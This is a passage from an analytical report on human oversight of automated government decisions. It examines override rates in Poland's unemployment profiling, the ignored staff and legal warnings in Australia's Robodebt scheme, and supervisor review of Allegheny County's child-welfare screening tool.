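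The record had a legitimate use. Among the sources for the 2022 study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list a ministry report on the reasons for changing profiles in 2014. An organisation needs such information to find faults in its software. But the ministry could have gathered it without discouraging overrides as much, for example by also asking counsellors to explain a random sample of the profiles they accepted.

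EDPS adds that counsellors had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override. The ministry's training materials named one occasion, saying that staff could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This advice is for catching people who lie to get help. It has counsellors question the person rather than the software, and would not help them decide what to do about an honest answer that the scoring handled badly.

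According to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The evidence for bans is weaker than the evidence that staff feared their supervisors. The only source EDPS cites on the Polish scheme, the AlgorithmWatch article, describes that fear but does not mention bans. The 2022 study treats managers as intermediaries who shaped how the ministry's policy reached staff, so bans in some offices are plausible, but it is unclear how many offices had one.

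A manager could ban overrides without changing the software or the law, so an inspector who checked only those would have missed the ban. Once the GDPR applied, in May 2018, a profile from an office with such a ban would probably have counted as solely automated under the regulators' guidelines, because the counsellor could not influence the result.

The ministry had created some of this confusion by wanting counsellors to have the final say and offices across the country to decide in the same way. Each override used the counsellor's authority but made decisions less uniform. Offices resolved this conflict differently. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many offices the computer's decision was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later analysis of the same scheme, groups the influences on counsellors into policy,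 organisation, professionalism and technology. Sztandar-Sztanderska writes that most earlier research had looked at the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines.

### Fitting the answers to the person

Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly, by choosing the answers that went into it. One question, about what made it difficult for a person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people kept mentioning both.

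Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with this. One ticked the nearest answer. She chose "too much competition" if she thought employers were avoiding a homeless person for having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Others kept asking questions until they found a listed problem connected with homelessness, such as poor health. Some made sure the person ended up in Profile III whatever the score.

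People also gave conditional answers. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness to work. According to HIIG, clerks in some offices adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected.

A counsellor who worked around the software had as much influence as one who overrode it, and did not have to give a reason. This may sometimes have been quiet resistance to a bad system, but putting homeless people in Profile III denied them nearly all the help an office had. The person being profiled could not object either, since she never saw the answers.

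These workarounds also distort the statistics, because the software recorded agreement when a counsellor chose answers to get the profile she wanted and then accepted the result. The 0.58% therefore leaves out an unknown number of cases in which a person, in effect, made the decision. The ministry also couldn't learn from a file marked "too much competition" that the list needed an entry for homelessness. These counsellors were in much the same position as the lender's reviewer who had authority but no reporting line.

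### How the scheme ended

Outside bodies brought the scheme to an end. Campaigners and Poland's data protection authority criticised it before it started. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, later reviewed the employment service and found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. AlgorithmWatch reports that the rules scored women differently from men, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in Profile III.

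The decisive challenge came from the Human Rights Commissioner, who took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. The Commissioner argued mainly that parliament should have specified in statute which data the software could use, rather than leaving this to the government. The Tribunal agreed in 2018. The government then proposed an amendment to abolish profiling by December 2019, and the offices stopped using it that year. The ruling did not depend on whether counsellors could really override the software, so it gives little guidance to anyone designing a similar role.

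In an official evaluation, 44% of the employment offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, yet counsellors had accepted more than 99% of the profiles in the early figures. An office can find profiling pointless without thinking that each profile is wrong, so the low override rate does not show that the staff were satisfied.

### What an override rate can show

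VioGén, a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of domestic violence, presents the same problem. According to EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which implies an override rate of about 5%, almost nine times the early Polish rate. This difference doesn't show that the Spanish police were better overseers, because an override rate depends on several things.

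Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $n$ the probability that a reviewer notices a wrong output, and $a$ the probability that she changes it once she has noticed. Let $f$ be the probability that she changes an output that was right. The override rate $r$ is then

$$r = e\,n\,a + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose for simplicity that reviewers never change a correct output, so that $f = 0$. The invented figures below all produce the VioGén rate.

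| Situation | Wrong outputs ($e$) | Noticed ($n$) | Changed once noticed ($a$) | Override rate ($r$) | Outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert reviewers | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | None |
| Deferential reviewers | 25% | 20% | 100% | 5% | 20% |
| Forbidden or risky overrides | 25% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

An organisation that sees only the 5% cannot tell which of these situations it is in. If $f$ is not zero, the situation could be even worse, because reviewers might be changing correct outputs and leaving wrong ones alone. A higher override rate is therefore not automatically better. The EDPS makes the more limited point that such close agreement in VioGén may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is.

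Each unknown in the formula needs its own evidence. To estimate $e$, a second reviewer could assess a random sample of cases without seeing the output. Comparing outputs with later events is often misleading. If police protect a woman because VioGén rates her at high risk, and nobody attacks her, the rating may still have been right.

To estimate $n$, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the output. This leaves a record of disagreement and makes them less likely to anchor on the output. An organisation could also plant errors, much as airport X-ray software inserts images of fictional threats into scans and tells screeners whether they caught them. An employment office or a police force would have to make sure nobody acted on a planted error.

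For $a$, the organisation needs to know about disagreements that did not lead to an override. If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the output, the organisation can count how often they disagreed with the output but accepted it anyway. It could also ask staff anonymously why they did so, and compare override rates between managers whose offices handle similar cases. A rate of zero under one manager and 5% under another would be a reason to ask whether the first had banned overrides. Repeating some interviews with a different counsellor would help show whether staff are adjusting the answers instead of overriding the output.

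Finally, the second reviewer could estimate $f$ by assessing the cases that people overrode. This is the easiest check to arrange because the organisation already has a list of those cases, but it provides no information about the errors that nobody corrected.

Some of this evidence exists for Poland in rough form. The auditors' findings make it unlikely that the profiles were nearly always right, although "right" is hard to define for a formula that the ministry had tuned to planned proportions. If 20% of profiles were wrong and counsellors never changed a correct one, an override rate of 0.58% would mean that they openly corrected about 3% of the errors. Interviews of four or five minutes would have kept $n$ low, and AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time to consider decisions in detail as the main reason for the low rate. Fear of supervisors and the typed justification would have lowered $a$.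 The 2022 study found that staff were critical of the algorithm, which is evidence against deference as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how many wrong profiles they noticed and left in place. Comparing each office's override rate with what its manager had told staff would have helped to separate the effect of a ban from that of rushed interviews.

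## Robodebt in Australia: staff who reported faults and were not answered

Polish counsellors could override their software, although some managers discouraged it. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had much less power over individual debts, so they depended on reporting faults. Government lawyers reported problems before the scheme began, and frontline officers reported them too, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

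Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to find and recover welfare overpayments. Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that found the scheme neither fair nor legal. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the inquiry's findings by chapter in its *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

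### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on her income in each fortnight. The tax office could supply only the pay her employer had reported for the year. Human Services compared that figure with the income she had declared and asked her to explain any difference. If she did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided her pay evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as what she had earned in each.

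Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, or A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the software calculates a debt, in dollars, of

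$$13 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{26{,}000}{26} - 100\right) = 5{,}850$$

In fact she owes nothing. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435.

If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software could have spread her pay over those months and found no debt. Averaging also works for people who earn the same every fortnight. Human Services had occasionally used averaging before 2015, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady.

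The department had reason to expect errors, because its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand. Averaging therefore rarely gave the right amount, though the figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

### The checks that went and the checks that stayed

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which the tax office's figures did not match the person's own. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a compliance officer would contact the person, examine the file and use legal powers to get details from the employer. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It dropped the officer's inquiries and left people to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier.

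People still did some of the work. In the first year, officers ran the process by hand while the department developed the online system, and this manual phase alone greatly increased the use of averaging. Human Services also offered a staff-assisted review to some of the people it had marked as vulnerable. After heavy criticism in early 2017, it added a manual step before any debt calculated by averaging.

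That step put a person back into the process without changing the method. In the three financial years from July 2017, Human Services still used averaging to calculate about 52% to 66% of debts. An officer who checks that the software averaged correctly can't help someone whose income should not have been averaged.

### What happened to the officers' reports

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. She then raised her concerns with her assistant director and director. In its briefings to its minister that year, the department reported unprecedented numbers of reviews but none of the staff's concerns.

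In January 2017 another long-serving employee went to a journalist and described five kinds of error, including income counted twice. The employee also said that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence they already had. In less than 15 minutes, the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response that did not address incorrect debts. He also asked Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, to call him about the allegations. A media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the Royal Commission took the new manual step as tacit confirmation that some were valid.

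On 25 January Campbell assured her staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that Taylor was worried that others were misleading Campbell. It dates her email to February, while the Attorney-General's Department gives 25 January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with either employee's concerns. The staff union also wrote to ministers and executives, and received little meaningful response.

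Taylor had reached Campbell, who had the power to ask for legal advice, warn the minister or suspend averaging. Human Services did suspend averaging in February 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review, then resumed it in August. The New Daily (2024) reports that the Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, later found that Campbell caused this resumption when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts were potentially inaccurate. Campbell could have answered Taylor without involving ministers, though closing the scheme permanently would probably have needed them, since Cabinet had approved it.

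### What happened to the lawyers' advice

In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the whole proposal. Wilson objected to her counterpart at Human Services and told her own secretary. But Human Services was designing the scheme, and she could not stop it.

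After lawyers objected to the plan, Social Services told Human Services that it needed new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, responded by removing any mention of averaging or legislation from the draft brief for the minister. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a later version that did mention legislative change. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle, and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The proposal itself had not changed, and the committee approved it.

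Human Services had no legal advice of its own on the scheme's use of averaging until January 2017, when its acting secretary asked for some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had officers drop the request. It also found that the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, knew that her lawyers had produced only weak arguments for averaging. She did not tell executives to get independent advice, and the Commission inferred that this was because she knew they did not want it.

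Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. Social Services had a lawyer who had co-written the 2014 advice write a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission considered this opinion wrong and thought pressure had influenced the lawyer. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had adjusted its process to meet the objection. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied on Social Services' assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

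Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. She asked to seek outside advice but did not get approval. Allyson Essex, an acting group manager, agreed to it in July 2018, and in August the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft that cast serious doubt on income averaging. Lumley gave Essex a folder with a chronology and all the legal advice, and in December she asked again what was happening, but nothing was being done. Social Services paid the firm's bill but never had the draft finalised. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* adds that the department did not urgently tell Human Services, which was still raising the debts.

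The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, gave the advice that ended averaging on 24 September 2019. By then two women had challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, took five weeks to inform the minister, Stuart Robert. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

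| Concern | Who received it | What the recipient could do | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Services' legal objection, January 2015 | Wilson | Object to Human Services and warn her secretary | 4 years 10 months |
| Taylor's first reports, early 2016 | Her supervisor, a help desk and two managers | Pass the concern on | Over 3½ years |
| Taylor's email, early 2017 | Campbell | Suspend averaging or get legal advice | About 2 years 9 months |
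| Clayton Utz draft, August 2018 | Essex | Have it finalised and brief the secretary and minister | 15 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion, September 2019 | Leon | Take it to the minister and stop averaging | 8 weeks |

The Solicitor-General's rank may explain part of the difference in speed, but the court cases probably mattered more. In October 2019 the department's barrister advised that it had no properly arguable defence to one of them, so the department could no longer keep the problem hidden by doing nothing.

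### Three failures with different remedies

Officers could not stop a debt. The department wanted the whole process to happen online, so in most cases no officer would see the debt. The whistleblower described instructions that kept officers from correcting the errors they did see. As with the lender's reviewer, the authority to stop individual debts would not have been enough, because the method had to change.

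The people who could change the method did not, though some of them may not have known enough to do so. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but according to an email it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission thought that either someone had told her the results orally or staff were afraid to deliver bad news. It found, however, that in 2017 Campbell herself decided that the consultants PwC should not deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme's deficiencies. By July of that year Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

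The tax office also had some power, because the scheme could not work without its data. In 2017, one of its directors asked Human Services to "cease and desist" using the data until it gave assurances about their use, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022). Human Services replied that the work had to continue, and the tax office kept supplying the data.

Savings targets discouraged staff from acting on reported faults. The budget included A$4.772 billion in expected savings, and the people running the scheme judged it by how many reviews they completed and how much they saved. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). By these measures, a false debt counted as a success unless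 someone overturned it, and an officer who stopped to check one lowered the totals. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

A better reporting line would not have corrected those targets. It could even have made the conflict worse, because every accurate report of a wrong debt also showed that the savings claimed from it were not real. Managers would have needed a different measure of success, such as the share of debts confirmed by an independent check.

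### A reporting line that produces an answer

Taylor knew whom to contact, which satisfied the wording of ISO/IEC 38507. She used every step of the reporting line, up to the head of the department, but did not get an answer.

An answer tells the person who raised a concern whether the organisation agrees, what it will do and who decided. By this standard, Campbell's message to all staff did not answer the criticism, because it only repeated the disputed claim. Silence benefits the person who should respond, because they never have to give a reason that someone else could examine. If Campbell had written to Taylor that averaging would continue, she would have had to explain why, and Taylor could have taken the explanation to the Ombudsman.

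The Commission recommended a deadline for dealing with draft legal advice but not for answering frontline staff. For staff feedback, it asks managers to have "constructive processes" for review and response. For draft legal advice, the department must within three months either have it finalised or record a decision not to, with reasons. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to decide what to do about the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before the scheme stopped raising debts on averaging alone. An official could still have invented a poor reason to drop the draft, but the reason would have been attributable to someone. Organisations could use the same rule for faults that reviewers report, with a limit of days instead of months.

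A prompt answer can still be worthless if the person giving it has a stake in it. In 2018 Leon asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for this, and pointed out that honest advice would have led to the question of why she had not given it a year earlier. Leon had used her reporting line properly and received a clear reply, so she had little reason to look further. An organisation therefore needs a second person who can answer, preferably one who did not help to design or defend the system.

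### Disputed findings

Several of the people involved gave the Royal Commission a different account. Campbell said she had failed to correct the misleading Cabinet paper through an oversight, but the Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and chose to stay silent. Morrison said officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but the Commission rejected this as untrue. Essex said she had told two colleagues about the Clayton Utz advice, but they denied it and the Commission believed them.

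The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six of those involved because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* explains. It then opened an investigation in April 2025. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two people. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either to prosecutors because key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

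The same investigation cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services, of corrupt conduct. This is some reason for caution about the Royal Commission's inferences on motive, such as its inference that Campbell and Musolino avoided legal advice because they feared what it would reveal. It doesn't show that the four acted well, because an official can ignore a warning without being corrupt. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the investigators for accepting implausible accounts and for hearing witnesses in private, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge between the two bodies.

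The finding that Campbell did not deal with staff concerns has stronger support. A separate public service inquiry found that she had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by not responding sufficiently to whistleblower complaints. It also found 13 breaches by Leon, to whom the Royal Commission had not attributed bad faith. According to SBS, the inquiry found that the department often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy.

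### Compensation and reform

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class-action settlement at A$1.2 billion, which probably overlaps with the other two figures. A further compensation settlement has followed.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. The agency told the Royal Commission that it had introduced training on how to escalate issues and new internal complaint mechanisms. Two of the recommendations concerned automated decisions across government, one on a consistent legal framework and the other on a body with power to monitor and audit the systems.

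Progress on those two has been slow. The Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from Tin Tức, says that public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025 and that the government has not announced when it will publish a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that the House of Representatives is still considering. The bill would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision and guarantee a right to request a review.

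The article also describes a newer case, from a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body. The government uses a tool to set how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who carry out the assessments are not allowed to correct the result. The rights in Chaney's bill would let older people challenge their scores afterwards but, as described, would not let assessors correct a score during the assessment.

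## A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania: overrides with a named approver

Robodebt's officers could not stop a debt, and the officials they warned did not answer them. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, cases go to a supervisor who can overrule the software and usually works in the same room as the staff. Supervisors have overruled it often, and a software fault later let researchers check whether they had done so in the right cases.

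### What the score predicts and who decides

Callers to Allegheny County's hotline report children who may be suffering abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some of these reports, such as those that allege sexual abuse. The county can generally choose whether to investigate the rest, which made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff "screen in" the reports they send for investigation and "screen out" the others. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, but wrongly screening out a report may leave a child in danger.

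Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped with this choice by giving reports a score from 1 to 20. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 reports and 800 kinds of administrative data. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and staff saw whichever score was higher. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

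The county's account and Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, together give the path from a call to a decision under the first version:

1. A call screener questions the caller, searches the county's records and assesses the danger to the child.
2. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and runs the tool.
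3. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the software flags the report for investigation by default.
4. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and can ask for more information.
5. The supervisor decides. To screen out a flagged report, the supervisor must override the default and record the reasons.
6. If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator who never sees the score assesses the family.

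The county called the flag "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could always override it. By 2024 the flag applied only to households with a child under 16. The county had also added an opposite default, which screens out a report if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, unless a supervisor overrides it.

In the terms of ISO/IEC 38507, the supervisor has the authority to decide, and the screener knows who decides. The screener also doesn't have to choose which cases to escalate, because they all go to the supervisor.

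### How often supervisors overrode the default

Allegheny County DHS reports that staff followed the flag in 61% of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies that they overrode 39%. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21% of flagged children. The researchers counted children rather than reports, and they used scores that the county recalculated after finding the software fault, so their figure leaves out flags that the fault produced by mistake.

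Even the lower figure is far higher than in Polish employment offices, where the override rate stayed below 4%. Allegheny's supervisors, like the Polish counsellors, had to write down their reasons, so this requirement alone probably doesn't explain why the counsellors overrode so rarely. We can't tell from either rate whether the overrides were right.

### What staff did with wrong scores

For roughly the first year and a half, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it miscalculated some families' scores, though usually only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how staff treated incorrect scores. They compared the score staff had seen with the score the model should have produced.

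The researchers' data ran from January 2015, before the tool was introduced, to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score and those where staff had no choice, leaving 11,802 reports covering 27,575 records of individual children. Staff still screened in about 45% of reports after the tool arrived, but they chose more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, which shows they were paying some attention to the tool.

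Staff screened in 66% of the cases that the software had flagged for investigation and overrode the other 34% of flags. When the flag was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. The 34% includes mistaken flags, so the gap between the override rates for mistaken and correct flags was larger than nine percentage points.

The evidence is clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because investigators, who had not seen the score, accepted more than half of the cases with scores that were too low in this range for services, compared with 15% of the rest. Outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high.

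These results are encouraging, but the corrected score is only what the model should have produced, and it may not match the child's actual risk. A family whose score should have been 17 instead of 18 may still have needed an investigation. Staff may also have avoided errors without noticing that the scores were wrong. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. If they relied mostly on the call and the records, their decisions would have followed the corrected score more closely than the displayed one.

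The overrides also did not fix the software, which kept producing wrong scores for new families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have caught the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they see a risk that staff would have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

### Racial disparities with and without staff discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and screened in every child with a score of 15 or higher. Their original data contained 51,750 entries, each representing one child in one report. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with nine points for staff decisions.

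Soon afterwards the county sent the researchers new data and advised them to exclude more cases in which staff had no choice. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with 35,697 entries.

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
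| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held with the new data, but the comparison is weaker in one respect. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 15 partly because the tool would then have screened in about as many children as staff did. With the new data, the tool would have screened in 58% of children at that threshold, well above the staff's rate for either group. Some of the difference between the tool's gap and the staff's could therefore come from the threshold. In the original data, however, the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold from 10 up.

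The accuracy result did not hold up. Cheng and colleagues had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. By that measure, the tool alone first appeared more accurate than staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but later appeared less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. A more basic problem with the measure is that an investigation can itself make a child's removal more likely.

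In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors to find out how staff had reduced the gap. Several believed that the tool scored families who used many public services too high, and adjusted for that. In one case a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was in custody. The family had used behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in the state's care. Most staff did not say they were trying to equalise the rates, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

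### Pressure over overrides

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same 13 people experienced disagreeing with the tool. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the mandatory flag. Staff did not know of an official limit, but they thought they had overridden too often in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

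Screeners also faced pressure in cases where the software had set no default. Cheng and colleagues say that screeners made their recommendations before running the tool, but Kawakami and colleagues watched one screener change a recommendation after seeing a high score that was below the mandatory threshold. The same screener had earlier said that the score had never changed a recommendation, so interviews alone would have missed this.

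The written reasons for an override were supposed to make staff reflect and to tell the tool's maintainers about possible errors. Staff found the writing tedious and rarely got a useful reply. One supervisor said that usually no one acknowledged reading the reasons. Others got replies but felt that these only explained why the score was right, and some stopped giving feedback. This part of the reporting line failed even though authority and access to someone who could decide were in place.

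The maintainers may sometimes have been right to defend a score. For example, staff believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but a larger number of children lowered it. Staff had little chance to learn this because the county deliberately told them little about the model, fearing they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Other complaints deserved investigation. One supervisor ran the tool repeatedly on a case, apparently without changing anything, and saw the score fall from 14 to 7.

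In 2018, the county added the type of allegation to the model because staff had asked for it. The interviews can't show how often staff gave in to pressure, or whether their judgement was better than the score when they did. But Kawakami and colleagues report that staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, so the override rates of 2016 to 2018 may not have continued.

### What supervisor approval adds

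A major advantage of this arrangement is that the supervisor responds to the screener before the tool's output takes effect. The screener can walk over to the supervisor's desk and point out facts the tool lacks, for instance that a father whose record raised the score is in jail and has no contact with the child. The supervisor can send the report back with questions or ask another supervisor's opinion. Because a supervisor decides every case, going to one doesn't make a screener look difficult.

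Supervisors' review also takes time. The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in 90 minutes, about six and a half minutes each. That is only slightly longer than the average profiling interview in Poland, although in Pennsylvania a screener had already gathered the facts and written the report.

A few supervisors therefore hold most of the power to override, and pressure on them affects everyone's cases. A screener may recognise a mistaken flag and recommend screening the report out, but a supervisor worried about the next monthly meeting may let the default stand. One screener told Cheng and colleagues, "I have very limited power." Supervisors also don't judge the report independently, because it comes with the screener's recommendation and the score.

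In the first version, a supervisor had to give reasons for screening out a family with a very high score, but no similar default applied to investigating a family with a very low one. This made sense if the county thought missing a child in danger was worse than an unnecessary investigation, but it also made mistaken high scores harder to correct than mistaken low ones. The newer low-risk default partly balances this by requiring an override to investigate a low-scoring family.

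### The county's case and its critics

Allegheny County DHS says that before it introduced the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county argues that the tool has improved these decisions and reduced racial disparities. It cites research by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers. Using reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison, they estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6% to 1.8%.

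This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because staff with the tool could treat families more equally than staff without it, even if the tool alone would have treated them less equally than either group. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the gap across all scores barely changed when Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis.

Critics object to the tool itself, however well staff use it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the argument that the child-welfare system already watches some families more than others, and that the resulting records build this disparity into the scores. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*, found higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households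 with disabled residents. The county also describes discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, some of whom said the money would be better spent on families.

County officials have answered such criticism partly by pointing out that staff can override the tool, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a summary of an Associated Press report. Ben Green warned that agencies would use human oversight to defend software in this way. The defence is stronger here than in many places because supervisors did override the flag, but it is weakened by staff's fear of being criticised for doing so. It doesn't address the objection that the county should not be scoring families at all.

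In August 2026 the county still presented the tool as current on its web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Stapleton and colleagues come from the first version, which the county replaced in November 2018. Rittenhouse's research also used scores from a later version. The interviews are from 2021. In 2024 the county planned to train new staff in how the tool works and to give screeners tailored feedback on when their overrides help or harm decisions. This feedback could address the complaint that reasons go unanswered, but only if staff can also use it to challenge the model.

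### Whether authority made the difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that giving people autonomy to contradict the tool reduced the harm from wrong scores. That reduction required some power to override, since without it every mistaken flag would have led to an investigation. It is much less clear that this arrangement made staff good at choosing which scores to reject, because no study compared them with similar staff who had more authority or less.

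Other explanations are plausible. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that staff could see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That experience becomes rarer as people leave, and at least four of the nine screeners interviewed in 2021 had never done the job without the tool.

The studies also differ on what authority screeners had. De-Arteaga and colleagues say screeners decided most cases themselves and needed a supervisor's approval only to dismiss a flagged one. Cheng and colleagues, Kawakami and colleagues, and the county all say supervisors made the final decision. If they are right, approval was not an extra step for flagged cases, which differed from other cases in the default, the written reasons and the attention that overrides attracted.

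Randomised experiments elsewhere have not settled the question. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, varied whether staff could see an algorithm's score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores, but the experiment did not vary who could overrule the algorithm.

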